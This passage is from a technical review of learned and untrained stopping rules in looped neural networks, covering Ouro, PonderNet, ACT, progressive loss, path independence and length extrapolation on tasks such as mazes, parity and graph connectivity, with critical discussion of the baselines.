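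On networks trained with fixed weights, the new gates came close to full accuracy with far fewer steps. When trained on top of jointly trained networks, the same kinds of gate did no better than the original gates. So these gates can represent a good stopping policy, and the limit comes from the states that joint training produced. PonderNet's loss also worked better here than the improvement-based target, which tended to make gates stop later. So the loss is a reasonable way to train a gate, as long as its weights can't affect the rest of the network.

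Simple confidence rules remained competitive with the new gates even on the better networks. The networks' predictions already contained most of the information about when to stop.

These experiments don't show that joint training always fails. Wu and colleagues got usable early steps from joint training in language models by combining a loss at every step with a strong prior. Popescu and colleagues say they have no evidence against learned stopping in principle, only against current ways of training it.

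### Ouro on six benchmarks

Popescu and colleagues also compared stopping rules on both released Ouro models, without retraining them. They used six multiple-choice benchmarks, which gives 12 comparisons between Ouro's gate and the best untrained rule.

Neither kind of rule was better in every comparison. The untrained rule was more accurate and used fewer steps in three. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, the smaller model scored 72.8% with the gate at 3.94 steps and 72.9% with a convergence rule at 3.13. The gate was more accurate and used fewer steps in two comparisons, including the smaller model on MMLU, which scored 67.6% with the gate at 3.75 steps and 67.3% with a convergence rule at 3.86. In another, the gate was equally accurate with fewer steps. In the remaining six, one rule was more accurate and the other used fewer steps. On OpenBookQA,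 a set of elementary science questions, the larger model scored 43.4% with the gate at 3.78 steps and 41.6% with a convergence rule at 2.63.

The accuracies differed by at most 1.8 points, and each result comes from a single run. The comparison also favours the untrained side, which could use a different rule for each benchmark. With a maximum of four steps, a rule has only three chances to stop early, and a convergence rule has two. These results can't show how the rules would compare in a model with dozens of steps.

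For the smaller model, Popescu and colleagues also report how much time the gate saves.

| Benchmark | Accuracy with four steps | Accuracy with gate | Average steps with gate | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 43.0% | 42.0% | 2.80 | 1.43× |
| ARC-Easy | 84.0% | 82.4% | 2.53 | 1.58× |
| ARC-Challenge | 60.2% | 59.5% | 2.65 | 1.51× |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.6% | 75.1% | 3.23 | 1.24× |

The gate made the model 1.24 to 1.58 times faster and lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1.6 points. Untrained rules made it 1.21 to 1.99 times faster, but the largest speedup lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. Each speedup is almost exactly four divided by the average number of steps, and the paper describes the times as measured in one place and estimated in another. The speedups are best read as what the model would gain if running time depended only on the number of steps. Ouro's released code doesn't achieve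 them, because it runs all four steps for every token and then selects which one to use.

A stopping rule can also take more time than it saves. In a timed test on the arithmetic task, a model using a convergence rule based on changes in the state ran for an average of 5.8 of 6 steps and was about 10% slower than with no rule.

### How the choice of threshold can decide the winner

When two curves cross, which one is better depends on the points compared. Popescu and colleagues give one point per rule for each Ouro benchmark and don't explain how they chose it. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026) tested whether the choice of point matters, using an analysis fixed before the final test data were opened.

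The study used the smaller Ouro model unchanged and made one stopping decision per multiple-choice question. The rules were Ouro's gate, seven untrained rules, and a small classifier that Pagadala trained to predict whether the model's answer would still change. Each rule's threshold had to save as many steps as possible while losing at most one point of accuracy. Pagadala enforced this limit in two ways:

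- The lenient procedure required the measured loss on development questions to be at most one point.
- The strict procedure also required the upper end of a confidence interval for that loss to be at most one point.

On 4,750 test questions from three benchmarks, the gate saved 35.9% of the steps under the lenient procedure, and the classifier saved 33.7%. However, the thresholds from that procedure broke the one-point limit on the test questions in five of six cases. Under the strict procedure, the classifier saved 23.9% and the gate 18.6%. The classifier also lost more accuracy, an average of 0.39 points compared with the gate's 0.08, so some of its extra saving came from giving up accuracy.

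Training the classifier seems to have added little. Under the strict procedure, the untrained KL rule saved 23.8%, almost exactly as much as the gate. The gate did better than the other six untrained rules, which saved 14.9% to 17.9%. The KL rule's advantage over the gate is less certain than it looks, because in an earlier cross-validated estimate on the development questions, the KL rule saved 20.7% and the gate 20.4%.

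The gate was safer than the classifier on unfamiliar questions. On Social IQa, a benchmark about social situations that was not used to choose the thresholds, the classifier stopped after step 2 on 1,785 of 1,930 questions and lost 3.3 points of accuracy. The gate lost none, but it saved only 2.8% of the steps. On PIQA, which tests everyday physical knowledge, the gate lost 0.1 points and saved 12.6%. Pagadala did not report results for the KL rule on either benchmark.

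### Results that favour learned gates

In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) adapted the smaller Ouro model to choose among listed options in up to eight steps, weighting the loss equally at every step. They left Ouro's gate unchanged and did not tune its threshold. Over 10,027 test decisions, the model with the gate used an average of 4.5 steps and matched the 72.0% accuracy it reached with all eight.

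This is a large saving compared with eight steps, but using four steps for every input already gave 71.6%. Most of the saving therefore came from not needing all eight steps, and little came from choosing the number of steps for each input. The result still shows that a learned gate can work well with states trained under fixed loss weights.

The strongest evidence for a gate comes from ordinary text. Wu and colleagues set a very low threshold for the gate of the larger Ouro model, which lowered the average to 2.44 steps per token. The prediction error was 1.27 bits per byte, compared with 1.25 when every token ran four steps. Assigning two or three steps at random, with the same average, gave 1.57. For tokens that ran more than one step, the last step before the gate stopped reduced the loss by between 1.1 and 1.7, while the next would have reduced it by less than 0.05. The gate clearly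 gave more steps to the tokens that needed them. Wu and colleagues did not test confidence or convergence rules here, and those might have selected the same tokens.

Keeping the error practically unchanged (within 0.0005 bits per byte) required a higher threshold and an average of 3.55 steps, a saving of about 11%. When tokens were processed in batches of 32 and each batch ran until its last token stopped, the saving was about 1%. These are best-case measurements, because stopped tokens still supplied keys and values at every step.

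The smaller Ouro model can save more computation when it generates answers to school mathematics problems. According to Wu and colleagues, Schwethelm and colleagues found that it kept its accuracy down to about 2.5 steps. Pagadala cites an engineering test in which accuracy on the same kind of problem fell by 7.35 points at about 2.2 of four steps (55%). Accuracy may therefore fall quite abruptly below about 2.5 steps.

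### When a constant number of steps is enough

A model's accuracy at each fixed number of steps limits what any stopping rule can gain. If a model does nearly as well with three steps as with eight, running every input for three steps already saves most of the computation. Wu and colleagues propose checking accuracy at fixed step counts before training a gate.

In Wu and colleagues' own models, the possible gain was small. At 140 million parameters, a model trained to run exactly three steps had an error only 0.02 bits per byte higher than one trained to run eight. A model with a gate, a loss at every step and a strong prior averaged 3.1 steps, and its error was about 0.02 bits per byte lower than a gateless model's at the same number of steps. However, the gateless model had trained with random step counts that were rarely as low as three. When Wu and colleagues retrained it with lower counts,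 the gate's advantage shrank to 0.006. The model with the gate was no better, beyond measurement noise, than the one trained to run exactly three steps.

A more direct test of the gate's choices kept its step counts but shuffled them among the tokens. This raised the error by 0.008 bits per byte, so the gate assigned steps better than chance, but its choices reduced the error only slightly.

ACT left less room to save computation. Wu and colleagues tried seven time penalties in models with up to eight steps, and only two made the number of steps vary much between tokens. With lower penalties, nearly every token used almost all eight steps, and with higher ones, tokens stopped after one or two. At the two intermediate penalties, ACT could cut the average to about 6.5 steps before a gateless model with the same number of steps did as well.

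Ouro's gate has far more to gain, because the larger model's error falls by about 0.32 bits per byte between 2.44 steps and four. Some of that drop may occur because Ouro predicts text poorly after two steps, and a model trained to run only two or three steps would probably predict text better at that depth. Nobody has trained such a model at Ouro's scale, so the gate's advantage over a model trained well with a constant step count is unknown.

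## Running repeated layers for more steps than in training

In 2018, Fojo and colleagues tested whether ACT's advantage over the one-step networks in Graves's experiments came from taking extra steps or from choosing how many to take for each input. They added a network that repeats every element the same number of times. They counted a task as solved at 98% accuracy.

| Task | Method | Average steps | Training updates needed |
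|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | ACT, best penalty | 1.81 | 53,000 |
| Parity | two repeats | 2 | 22,000 |
| Addition | ACT, best penalty | 5.08 | 899,000 |
| Addition | three repeats | 3 | 997,000 |
| Addition | five repeats | 5 | 514,000 |

Two repeats were enough to solve parity, and training took less than half as long as with ACT, although ACT used slightly fewer steps. Three repeats solved addition with fewer steps than any successful ACT setting. The number of repeats also needs tuning. Two repeats could not solve addition, and with too many, accuracy rose early in training and then fell. Fojo and colleagues suspected that exploding gradients caused the drop.

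The comparison is small, and the fixed version also uses only its last state for output, while ACT averages its states. Still, it provided no evidence that choosing the number of steps for each input made the networks more accurate. Like Graves's experiments, it did not test extrapolation. A looped model might extrapolate without learned stopping if the experimenter runs it for more steps than in training.

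### Easy training problems, harder test problems

Schwarzschild and colleagues tried this in 2021 with convolutional networks, which process each position of an image or string together with its neighbours. Besides prefix sums, they trained networks on 50,000 9 × 9 mazes and tested them on 13 × 13 mazes. Networks trained with 20 steps solved about half of the larger mazes when run for 20 steps and more than 70% when run for 25. Extra steps also helped modestly on the harder chess puzzles.

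Adding depth to an ordinary network did not have the same effect. On prefix sums, fixed-depth networks with 132, 264 and 528 layers all fitted their 32-bit training data well, but the best scores were 53% on 40-bit strings and 27% on 44-bit strings, and the deepest network did not achieve either score. The looped networks exceeded 90% on longer strings with far fewer layers in total.

Two choices by Schwarzschild and colleagues make these results look better. Training on prefix sums was unstable, so they kept only the networks that reached 100% accuracy on the training data. They also took each answer from the step at which the network was most confident, and the choice of step mattered even on small examples. In one maze they plotted, the output was correct for two steps and then a few pixels flipped.

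### Overthinking and two remedies

Bansal and colleagues named this problem overthinking in 2022. They found that the earlier networks could fail completely when they ran for too long, even on problems only slightly larger than those in training. Confidence-based stopping helped a little, but the networks could not solve 512-bit prefix sums or 59 × 59 mazes at any step.

Their first remedy was input injection. The second was a change to the training loss, called progressive loss, which teaches the block to improve a partial solution from wherever it starts. For each batch, training does the following:

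1. It picks a random number of steps $n$ and a further random number $k$, with $n + k$ at most 30.
2. It runs the network for $n$ steps without recording gradients.
3. It runs $k$ more steps, scores the answer and sends the gradient back through those $k$ steps only.

For example, if $n = 12$ and $k = 7$, the network has to give the right answer at step 19, but the gradient treats the state after step 12 as a fixed starting point. The block can't rely on behaving differently at a particular step, because a state that starts the $k$ trained steps in one batch may fall in the middle of them in another. The total loss mixes this progressive loss with the ordinary loss after 30 steps. The best mix ranged from progressive loss alone on prefix sums to a progressive loss weight of only 0.01 on mazes.

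With both injection and progressive loss, networks trained on 32-bit strings solved 97% of 512-bit prefix sums after about 200 steps. Injection alone reached the same accuracy but needed about twice as many steps. Networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes averaged 97% on 59 × 59 mazes with both methods and 83% with injection alone. Progressive loss without injection did not produce successful extrapolation on either task. Fixing the starting point at $n = 0$ during training, instead of choosing it at random, lowered accuracy on 512-bit strings from 97% to 90%.

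The networks also solved 74 of 100 mazes of size 201 × 201 when run for 2,000 steps, equivalent to about 10,000 layers. In 20 of the 26 failures, only one pixel out of 166,464 was wrong.

Accuracy on prefix sums and mazes rose and then stayed level as the number of steps grew. Bansal and colleagues tested how stable the answers were by changing the network's state after 50 steps, when it had already solved a 13 × 13 maze. When they replaced the state with zeros, the network solved the maze again. When they substituted the state from a different maze, a network with injection returned to the solution of the maze it was receiving as input, while a network without injection gave the solution of the other maze.

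Bansal and colleagues concluded that such networks need no stopping rule, learned or otherwise. This holds for accuracy on the tasks they tried, and it sets a demanding baseline for learned stopping on mazes. But without a stopping rule, someone has to choose a number of steps large enough for the hardest input, and the network then runs for just as long on every easy input. If answers remain correct once the network has found them, a stopping rule can reduce this computation but can't improve accuracy.

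Another experiment suggests that training networks to finish quickly can damage extrapolation. Bansal and colleagues tried a loss that penalises run time by giving later steps larger weights. Those networks solved only 72% (± 9 points) of 512-bit strings. They solved more than 99% of mazes in training and 94% at 33 × 33, but none at 59 × 59. The results are preliminary and this penalty differs from ACT's ponder cost, but a halting unit trained to save steps might harm extrapolation in a similar way.

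### Final states that do not depend on the start

Recovery from a corrupted state is an example of path independence, the term used in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022). A looped model is path independent on an input if it reaches the same long-run behaviour from any starting state. The rule $x_{t+1} = (x_t + 1)/2$ has this property because it approaches 1 from any starting value. The rule $x_{t+1} = x_t + 1$ does not, because its value always depends on the starting value and the number of steps.

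Anil and colleagues hypothesised that path-independent models make better use of extra steps. Such a model reaches the same final state wherever it starts, so an error partway through a run, which amounts to a new starting point, doesn't change the result. To compute their measure of path independence, the asymptotic alignment score, they run the model on two inputs, A and B, from a state of zeros until it settles. They then run it on A again from B's final state, and on B from A's. The score is the average cosine similarity between the two final states for the same input, so a score of 1 means that they point in the same direction.

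Across prefix-sum and maze networks with different depths, learning rates and training methods, this score correlated strongly with accuracy when the networks ran for many steps. Anil and colleagues also searched for starting states that would make a network give wrong answers. These states reduced the accuracy of a maze network with a score of 0.32 from 87% to 0%, while a maze network with a score of 1.00 stayed at 100%.

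The correlation between path independence and accuracy on longer strings could have another cause, so the researchers retrained 12 prefix-sum networks with changes meant to raise or lower path independence. Starting half of each training batch from random noise raised both the path independence score and accuracy on longer strings, as did randomly varying the number of training steps. Penalizing agreement between runs from different starts lowered both. These results are better evidence than the correlation alone that path independence improves accuracy, but each change may have other effects. For example, varying the number of training steps also widens the range of step counts the block is trained on.

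The noisy starts could even make up for training with very few steps. Some networks trained with only five layers' worth of steps did poorly at that depth because they were still far from settling, but scored perfectly when they ran for many more steps at test time. Networks also don't need to settle on a single state. One maze network ended in a repeating cycle of states but still solved over 99.9% of mazes, because it reached that cycle from any start.

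Path independence requires input injection. If a network reaches the same final state from every starting state, and the problem enters only through the starting state, the final state can't depend on the problem. Labovich shows that as a loop without injection settles on a fixed point, the effect of its input on the final state shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. During training, the gradient then carries almost no information about which fixed point each input should reach. Labovich also proves that injection works most reliably when the state is normalised after every step. This combination allows fixed points that attract nearby states and vary smoothly with the input.

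### Matching the number of steps to the length

Fan and colleagues took another approach to extrapolation: they supply the number of steps, so their looped transformers do not have to hold an answer indefinitely. They train on problems of length 1 to 19, running $n$ steps for a problem of length $n$ and computing the loss only on the final answer.

The intermediate states have no training targets, but the varied problem lengths constrain them. The loss is computed after step 12 for a problem of length 12 and after step 11 for a problem of length 11, and the same block has to work for both. Fan and colleagues expected this to make the block more likely to learn a step that can be repeated any number of times.

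Five networks were trained per task, and each was tested on 6,400 random problems at every length. On addition and on copying a string of bits, the looped models were still almost perfect ten places beyond the training range, where ordinary transformers that generate one symbol at a time failed. Ordinary transformers differ from looped models in several ways, so a more informative baseline is the same looped model with the number of steps fixed at the training maximum. Models that matched the number of steps to the input length generally did better than this baseline. Varying the number of steps therefore helped here, but a simple formula based on length was enough to choose it.

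Fan and colleagues also tried stopping at the most confident step, without telling the network the required number. For each step $t$ up to a maximum, the network's most likely answer is $\hat{y}^{(t)}$, and the rule chooses

$$T = \arg\min_t \big(-\ln P_t(\hat{y}^{(t)})\big)$$

where $P_t$ is the probability that the network gives to its own answer at that step. The network has to run all the steps before the rule can choose one.

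Averaging this confidence over all test problems of a given length, and choosing one step for all of them, gave close to 100% accuracy in the plotted examples. Choosing a step separately for each problem worked almost as well on addition, copying, multiplication and listing the distinct symbols in a string. On these tasks, the networks kept the right answer for some steps after finding it, although nothing in training required this. On parity and counting the ones in a string, the networks did not keep the right answer, and choosing a step for each problem was clearly worse. Pooling thousands of problems of the same length averages out errors in individual confidence scores, but a deployed model seldom has such a set.

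This instability comes from what the networks learned, not from parity itself. In Fan and colleagues' hand-written parity program, only zeros arrive after the last bit, so the program could run forever without changing its answer. Training never scored the networks after step $n$, so nothing in training favored a solution with this property.

### Why longer inputs eventually fail

Even with the right number of steps, these models fail on sufficiently long inputs. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) studied the internal workings of small looped transformers to find out why. They used two designs, one of which was Fan and colleagues' design that matches the number of steps to the input length. The main task was to follow a chain of relations from a starting entity, such as "the employer of the sister of X", and the training inputs had at most 11 relations.

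In the matched design, one position at the end of the input holds the current entity. At each step, attention from that position selects the next relation in the chain, and the block applies it. Each relation's state also carries a signal marking whether the relation is ready for use or already used. Liang and colleagues tested this signal on inputs with 19 relations. When they replaced the state of the 14th relation with its later, "used" state, the model got that part of the chain right only 9% of the time. Adding back the "ready" signal restored accuracy to 94%, the same as without interference. The model therefore reuses the same mechanism well beyond the lengths it trained on.

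The mechanism weakens as the chain grows. The difference between "ready" and "used" has a strength of about 28 on their scale up to the 15th relation, 16 at the 21st and 9 at the 23rd. The state that holds the current entity also deteriorates. On inputs of length 30, the model applied relations 12 to 19 correctly only 5.5% of the time. When Liang and colleagues replaced this state with the corresponding one from a run on only the first 20 symbols, accuracy rose to 84%.

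In their other design, which has no input injection and was trained with random step counts, extra steps can make an intermediate result unusable even though it remains readable. The model passes intermediate entities along the positions of the input. Soon after it computes an entity, the next position can use that entity to continue the chain. Some steps later, the entity can still be read from the state in 97% of cases, but a score for using it in the next link has dropped from 0.65 to 0.04.

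Neither design reliably repairs its mistakes, so errors accumulate. If $h_k$ is the chance that the first error occurs at link $k$, given that all earlier links were right, the chance of a fully correct chain of length $K$ is

$$S_K = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_K)$$

With a constant error rate of 2%, accuracy is 80% for 11 links and 55% for 30. If $h_k$ also rises along the chain, as the weakening signals suggest, accuracy falls faster. In contrast, Bansal and colleagues' maze-solving networks recovered even after losing their whole state. The tasks and architectures also differ, so this contrast doesn't show that progressive loss would fix the problem.

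Correct answers on longer inputs also don't prove that a network follows the intended procedure. Liang and colleagues tested repeated arithmetic in which each step multiplies the current number by an input, adds one and keeps the remainder after division by $M$. In their tests, Fan and colleagues' design extrapolated for every composite $M$ but only one prime, 11. When $M$ is composite, many multiplications discard information. If $M = 50$ and the next multiplier is 10, only the current number's remainder after division by 5 still matters. The network can then ignore part of the earlier calculation, and in several such cases Liang and colleagues found few traces of the early intermediate results. A network that succeeds on a task with such shortcuts may therefore fail on a version without them.

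### A theory of how many steps are useful

*Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) works out exactly what happens when a much simpler looped model runs past its training depth. The task is graph connectivity, in which the model receives a graph with $N$ vertices and must determine, for every pair, whether a path of edges joins them. A component is a group of vertices that are all joined in this way.

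The input is a matrix $P$ that describes a random walk. Row $i$ gives the probabilities of staying at vertex $i$ or moving to each neighbour, and $P^m$ gives the probabilities after $m$ moves. After many moves, a walk is about equally likely to be anywhere in its component and is never outside it, so a high power of $P$ shows which vertices share a component.

The state after $t$ steps turns out to have a simple form:

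$$H_t = w_t\,P^{3^t} + (1-w_t)\,E, \qquad w_t = \gamma^{(3^t-1)/2}$$

Each step triples the length of the walk. $E$ is a uniform matrix with every entry equal to $1/N$, so it contains no information about the graph. The weight $w_t$ determines how much graph information remains. The number $\gamma$ summarizes everything the model learns in training. It is the ratio of how strongly the block's weights amplify differences between vertices to how strongly they amplify the uniform part. If $\gamma = 1$, the model computes ever longer walks and loses no graph information. If $\gamma < 1$, each step also moves the state towards $E$.

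With $K$ training steps, the loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\kappa\,(1-w_K)^2 + \delta\,w_K^2\big]$$

Here $\kappa$ is the average number of components beyond the first, and $\delta$ is the average squared error that remains because the walk has not finished spreading after $K$ steps. A low weight loses the boundaries between components, while a high weight keeps the errors of the unfinished walk. Setting the derivative to zero gives $w_K = 1/(1 + \delta/\kappa)$, and therefore

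$$\gamma = (1 + \delta/\kappa)^{-2/(3^K-1)}$$

Training settles on a ratio below 1 unless the walk has finished spreading on every training graph. This reduces the loss at step $K$, but the same bias applies again at every later step.

### A block trained with two steps

Suppose that $K = 2$ and the error ratio $\delta/\kappa$ is 0.5. Then $\gamma = 1.5^{-1/4} \approx 0.904$.

| Step | Moves in the walk | Power of $\gamma$ | Weight on graph information |
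|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 27 | 13 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 81 | 40 | 0.02 |

Although the ratio is close to 1, its exponent roughly triples at each step, so almost all the graph information is gone two steps past the training depth.

To turn the state into an answer, the model divides each entry $H_{ij}$ by $\sqrt{H_{ii}H_{jj}}$ and counts vertices $i$ and $j$ as connected if the result exceeds a threshold, 0.5 in the experiments. Distant vertices in the same component score below the threshold if the model runs for too few steps, while running for too many lets the uniform part raise the scores of pairs in different components above it.

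Yang and colleagues prove that every pair is right if the number of steps lies between two limits. With a threshold of 0.5, these are

$$\log_3\frac{\ln(3s)}{-\ln\rho} \;<\; t \;<\; \log_3\!\left[1 + \frac{3^K-1}{\ln(1+\delta/\kappa)}\,\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{N}{s}\Big)\right]$$

where $s$ is the size of the largest component and $\rho$, a number between 0 and 1, measures how slowly the walk spreads in the test graph. (It is the largest eigenvalue of $P$ below 1.) The lower limit depends only on the test graph and the threshold. The upper limit depends mostly on the bias learned in training, but it also falls as the largest component takes up more of the graph. The limits are cautious, so a number of steps just outside them may work too.

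Two graphs with 32 vertices show how much the useful number of steps can move. The first consists of two groups of 16, in which every vertex has an edge to every other vertex in its group. The second consists of eight separate paths of four vertices. Applying the block from the table to both gives these results:

- **Two groups of 16:** only step 2 is fully correct. At step 3, pairs in different groups score 0.58, so the model joins the two groups.
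- **Eight short paths:** only step 3 is fully correct. At step 2, the two ends of a path score 0.44, so the model misses their connection.

No single number of steps solves both graphs. A stopping rule has to choose a number that works for the given input, and for each of these graphs only one number works. The rule can't rely on input size alone, because both graphs have 32 vertices.

### From 4-vertex to 16-vertex paths

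Better training can widen the ranges of step counts that work enough for them to overlap. Yang and colleagues trained a block with three steps on eight paths of four vertices and tested it on two paths of 16 vertices. The model recovered every connection when run for six steps. It missed true connections with far fewer steps and produced false ones with far more.

Three steps are nearly enough for the walk to spread along a 4-vertex path, so the error ratio in this example is only about 0.0002. At the ideal value of $\gamma$, the formulas then guarantee success from step 3 to step 11 on the short paths and from step 6 to step 10 on the long ones. Six steps would solve both, so a well-chosen fixed number of steps is sufficient.

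Yang and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the training depth is large enough for the training graphs, the block can run for one fixed number of steps, chosen without looking at the test graph, and solve every graph whose lower limit is below that number. The guaranteed number of extra steps grows exponentially as the training depth increases beyond what the training graphs need. In experiments on random graphs with 128 vertices, accuracy rose and then fell with the number of test steps, as the theory predicts, and blocks trained with more steps worked over a wider range of test steps.

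In practice, using more steps in training can stall it. From a starting ratio of about 0.96, blocks trained with up to four steps reached the best value, while those trained with six or eight barely improved. At six steps, the initial weight on graph information is 0.96 to the power of 364, less than one in a million, so the gradient almost vanishes. Starting at about 0.999 avoided this, but a block with that ratio already extrapolates fairly well before any training.

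The theory relies on strong simplifications. The model uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax function that ordinary transformers use to turn attention scores into weights. It also has no feed-forward layers and no residual connections, which add a block's input to its output in ordinary transformers. The initial weights treat all vertices alike, and the training analysis averages over the whole distribution of graphs instead of a finite sample.

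The missing input injection probably matters most for the upper limit. The network receives the graph only at the start, and with $\gamma$ below 1 the state approaches $E$ regardless of the graph. Labovich's analysis predicts this kind of fixed point for loops without injection. Bansal and colleagues' maze networks received the maze at every step and kept their answers, so on those tasks a stopping rule only had to avoid stopping too early. Injection does not guarantee that a network keeps its answers, since Fan and colleagues' parity networks also had injection but still lost correct answers after a few extra steps.

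## Learned stopping tested on longer and harder inputs

Bansal and colleagues' networks needed no stopping rule to solve mazes much larger than those in training, but on other tasks looped models lose a correct answer if they run for too long. A halting unit might prevent this if it still stops at a good step on unfamiliar inputs. Four experiments have tested whether it does: one on parity, one on images of contours and mazes, one on addition, and one on modular arithmetic and a set of classic algorithms. Their results differ on how much learned stopping helps. The choice of baseline matters a great deal because a halting unit usually changes how a network trains as well as when it stops.

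### Parity with more nonzero entries

Banino and colleagues tested PonderNet on parity with vectors of 96 elements. Training vectors had 1 to 48 nonzero entries and test vectors had 49 to 96. The network had seen nonzero values at every position during training, so only their number was new. PonderNet was almost perfectly accurate on the test vectors and took about five steps, while ACT stayed at chance (50%). Both results cover ten training runs.

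Five steps are too few for the serial method, which handles one bit at a time. The nonzero entries are either 1 or −1, and only the ones count towards the answer. If the two values are equally common, test vectors contain about 24 to 48 ones on average, so even a network that skipped all other entries would need at least 24 steps, and the experiment allowed no more than 20. A pairwise tree over all 96 positions would need seven rounds.

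The network must therefore combine many entries per step, or about 10 to 19 nonzero entries if it divides them evenly among the steps. It can do so because it receives the whole vector at every step, and each of its 128 units computes a weighted sum of all the entries. The experiment doesn't show how the network computes the parity from these sums.

ACT used the same recurrent network, optimiser and step cap as PonderNet, so neither repetition nor network size explains the gap. But the two methods also train the network differently, so the comparison doesn't show that PonderNet's stopping decisions caused the gap.

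It is also unclear whether ACT failed to extrapolate or failed to learn parity at all. On the ordinary 64-element task, ACT succeeded at only a few settings of the time penalty. For the 96-element task, Banino and colleagues don't report ACT's accuracy on vectors with 1 to 48 nonzero entries. If it was at chance on those vectors too, its score on the harder ones doesn't measure extrapolation.

The extrapolation results lack the more important baseline, a fixed-step network. The paper includes a recurrent network without halting, but only in a comparison of total computation. Fojo and colleagues had already solved ordinary parity in 2018 by repeating every input twice, so a network that always takes five steps might well have matched PonderNet here.

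Banino and colleagues note that five steps is almost twice what PonderNet took on the ordinary parity test, and they interpret this as adaptation to a more complex task. But the two figures come from different networks, one trained on 64-element vectors and the other on 96-element vectors. Showing that a network takes more steps on harder inputs requires step counts from the same network on both ranges.

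### Longer contours and larger mazes

*Adaptive recurrent vision performs zero-shot computation scaling to unseen difficulty levels* (Veerabadran, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2023) tested ACT on images. In the first task, PathFinder, each image contains two long contours made of short segments, along with shorter distractors. Two disks mark contour ends, and the network must decide whether both disks are on the same contour. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. The training images had contours of 9, 14 and 18 segments, and the harder test images had contours of 21 or 24.

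The second task uses mazes from Schwarzschild and colleagues. The networks were trained on 9 × 9 and 15 × 15 mazes, then tested on 19 × 19 and 25 × 25 mazes. A maze counts as solved only if every pixel of the output is right.

Three of the networks had ACT:

- LocRNN is a new design modelled on how the visual cortex links the parts of a contour.
- ConvGRU is an older design with gates, which control how much of the state changes at each step.
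- R-ResNet-30 repeats a residual block with the same weights and has no gates.

The main comparison network was hConvGRU, which is also gated but has no halting unit. It ran either for the number of steps used in training or until its state settled, meaning that the change between successive states fell below a tenth of the change between the first two. All the networks had about the same number of trainable parameters.

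The table gives accuracy in per cent, with standard errors where the paper reports them.

| Network | Stopping rule | 21 segments | 24 segments | 19 × 19 mazes | 25 × 25 mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LocRNN | ACT | 92.9 ± 0.9 | 85.8 ± 5.6 | 86.8 ± 2.9 | 50.0 ± 4.5 |
| ConvGRU | ACT | 82.6 ± 4.8 | 74.1 ± 6.5 | 75.1 ± 12.0 | 46.9 ± 4.2 |
| hConvGRU | training number of steps | 64.2 | 58.4 | 16.2 ± 2.7 | 5.3 ± 0.3 |
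| hConvGRU | settled state | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.3 ± 6.0 | 21.4 ± 2.8 |
| R-ResNet-30 | ACT | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet-30 | fixed depth | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |

On new inputs of the training sizes, LocRNN scored 97.1% on contours and 98.4% on mazes. Compared with those scores, it lost little accuracy on contours of 21 segments and about half its accuracy on the largest mazes. Each network had three training runs, but hConvGRU learned the contour task in only one, and its contour scores come from that run.

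Both gated networks with ACT did much better than hConvGRU, but their architectures also differ from hConvGRU's. The table has no LocRNN or ConvGRU without a halting unit, so it can't separate the effect of ACT from the effect of the underlying network. On inputs within the training range, hConvGRU was already well behind on contours, at 89.7%. On mazes it was slightly ahead of LocRNN, at 99.7%, so the gap there appears only at larger sizes.

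Veerabadran and colleagues provide a better baseline in a separate set of plots for the contour task, which compare recurrent networks with and without ACT after training with 12 steps. They don't give numbers for these curves, but conclude from them that ACT saves computation, because the networks with ACT stop after fewer steps than the others need.

### What the other stopping rules reveal

The two hConvGRU rows come from the same trained networks, so they differ only in when the network stops. On 19 × 19 mazes, the settling rule, which involves no learned stopping, raised accuracy from 16.2% to 50.3% and closed almost half of the gap to LocRNN. On 25 × 25 mazes, it closed about a third. A good part of ACT's apparent advantage on mazes may therefore come from not being tied to the number of steps used in training, which an untrained rule also achieves.

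On the longer contours, the settling rule did worse than a constant number of steps and fell to chance. Veerabadran and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the rule can stop too soon, because early in a maze run the network may give a stable output that marks no route. But this explanation concerns mazes, where the rule helped. The second is that expressive recurrent networks may never settle.

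The second fits the contour results better. For contours of the training lengths, the settling rule and the constant number of steps gave almost identical accuracy, 89.65% and 89.66%. This would happen if the state hardly ever settled and the network ran to its limit. With a higher limit for the longer contours, the network may have kept running until it lost the correct answer. The paper gives no step counts for this rule, so this is a guess.

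These results are for one hand-made rule with one threshold. A confidence rule, or a larger constant chosen on held-out data, might have done better.

### A weight-tied network that failed despite halting

Weight sharing and a halting unit are not enough by themselves. R-ResNet-30 has both, but it scored 49.4% on contours and 0% on mazes even at the training sizes, so its failure on harder inputs isn't a failure of extrapolation. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's lack of features such as gates.

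Learned stopping can't fully explain extrapolation on mazes. Schwarzschild and colleagues, and later Bansal and colleagues, solved mazes from the same benchmark using weight-tied residual networks with no gates or halting unit. Bansal and colleagues' networks extrapolated from 9 × 9 to 59 × 59 mazes, while LocRNN solved half of the 25 × 25 mazes after training on two sizes. The architectures and training methods differ, but these results make it hard to argue that mazes require learned stopping.

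It also raises the possibility that ACT itself stopped R-ResNet-30 from learning. A network can get stuck with too few steps early in training, as happened in Sapunov's sudoku experiments. Running R-ResNet-30 without ACT would test this, but the paper reports its results only with ACT.

### Whether the networks ran past their training limit

The networks used more steps on longer contours. Nine-segment contours typically took 4 to 6 steps, while most contours of 21 and 24 segments took 9 steps in LocRNN and up to 7 in ConvGRU. These counts are higher than those the networks chose for easy training images, but lower than the training limit of 12. The paper's claim that the networks used more steps on harder inputs than they ever used in training therefore needs qualifying for contours.

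The contour experiment therefore tests whether the halting unit picks a suitable number of steps within the range used in training. It doesn't show that the repeated block keeps working at depths it never reached in training. On mazes, the number of steps rose with the length of the solution, and the larger mazes took more steps than the training mazes. The paper doesn't give the step limit used in training on mazes, so it is unclear whether the networks went past it.

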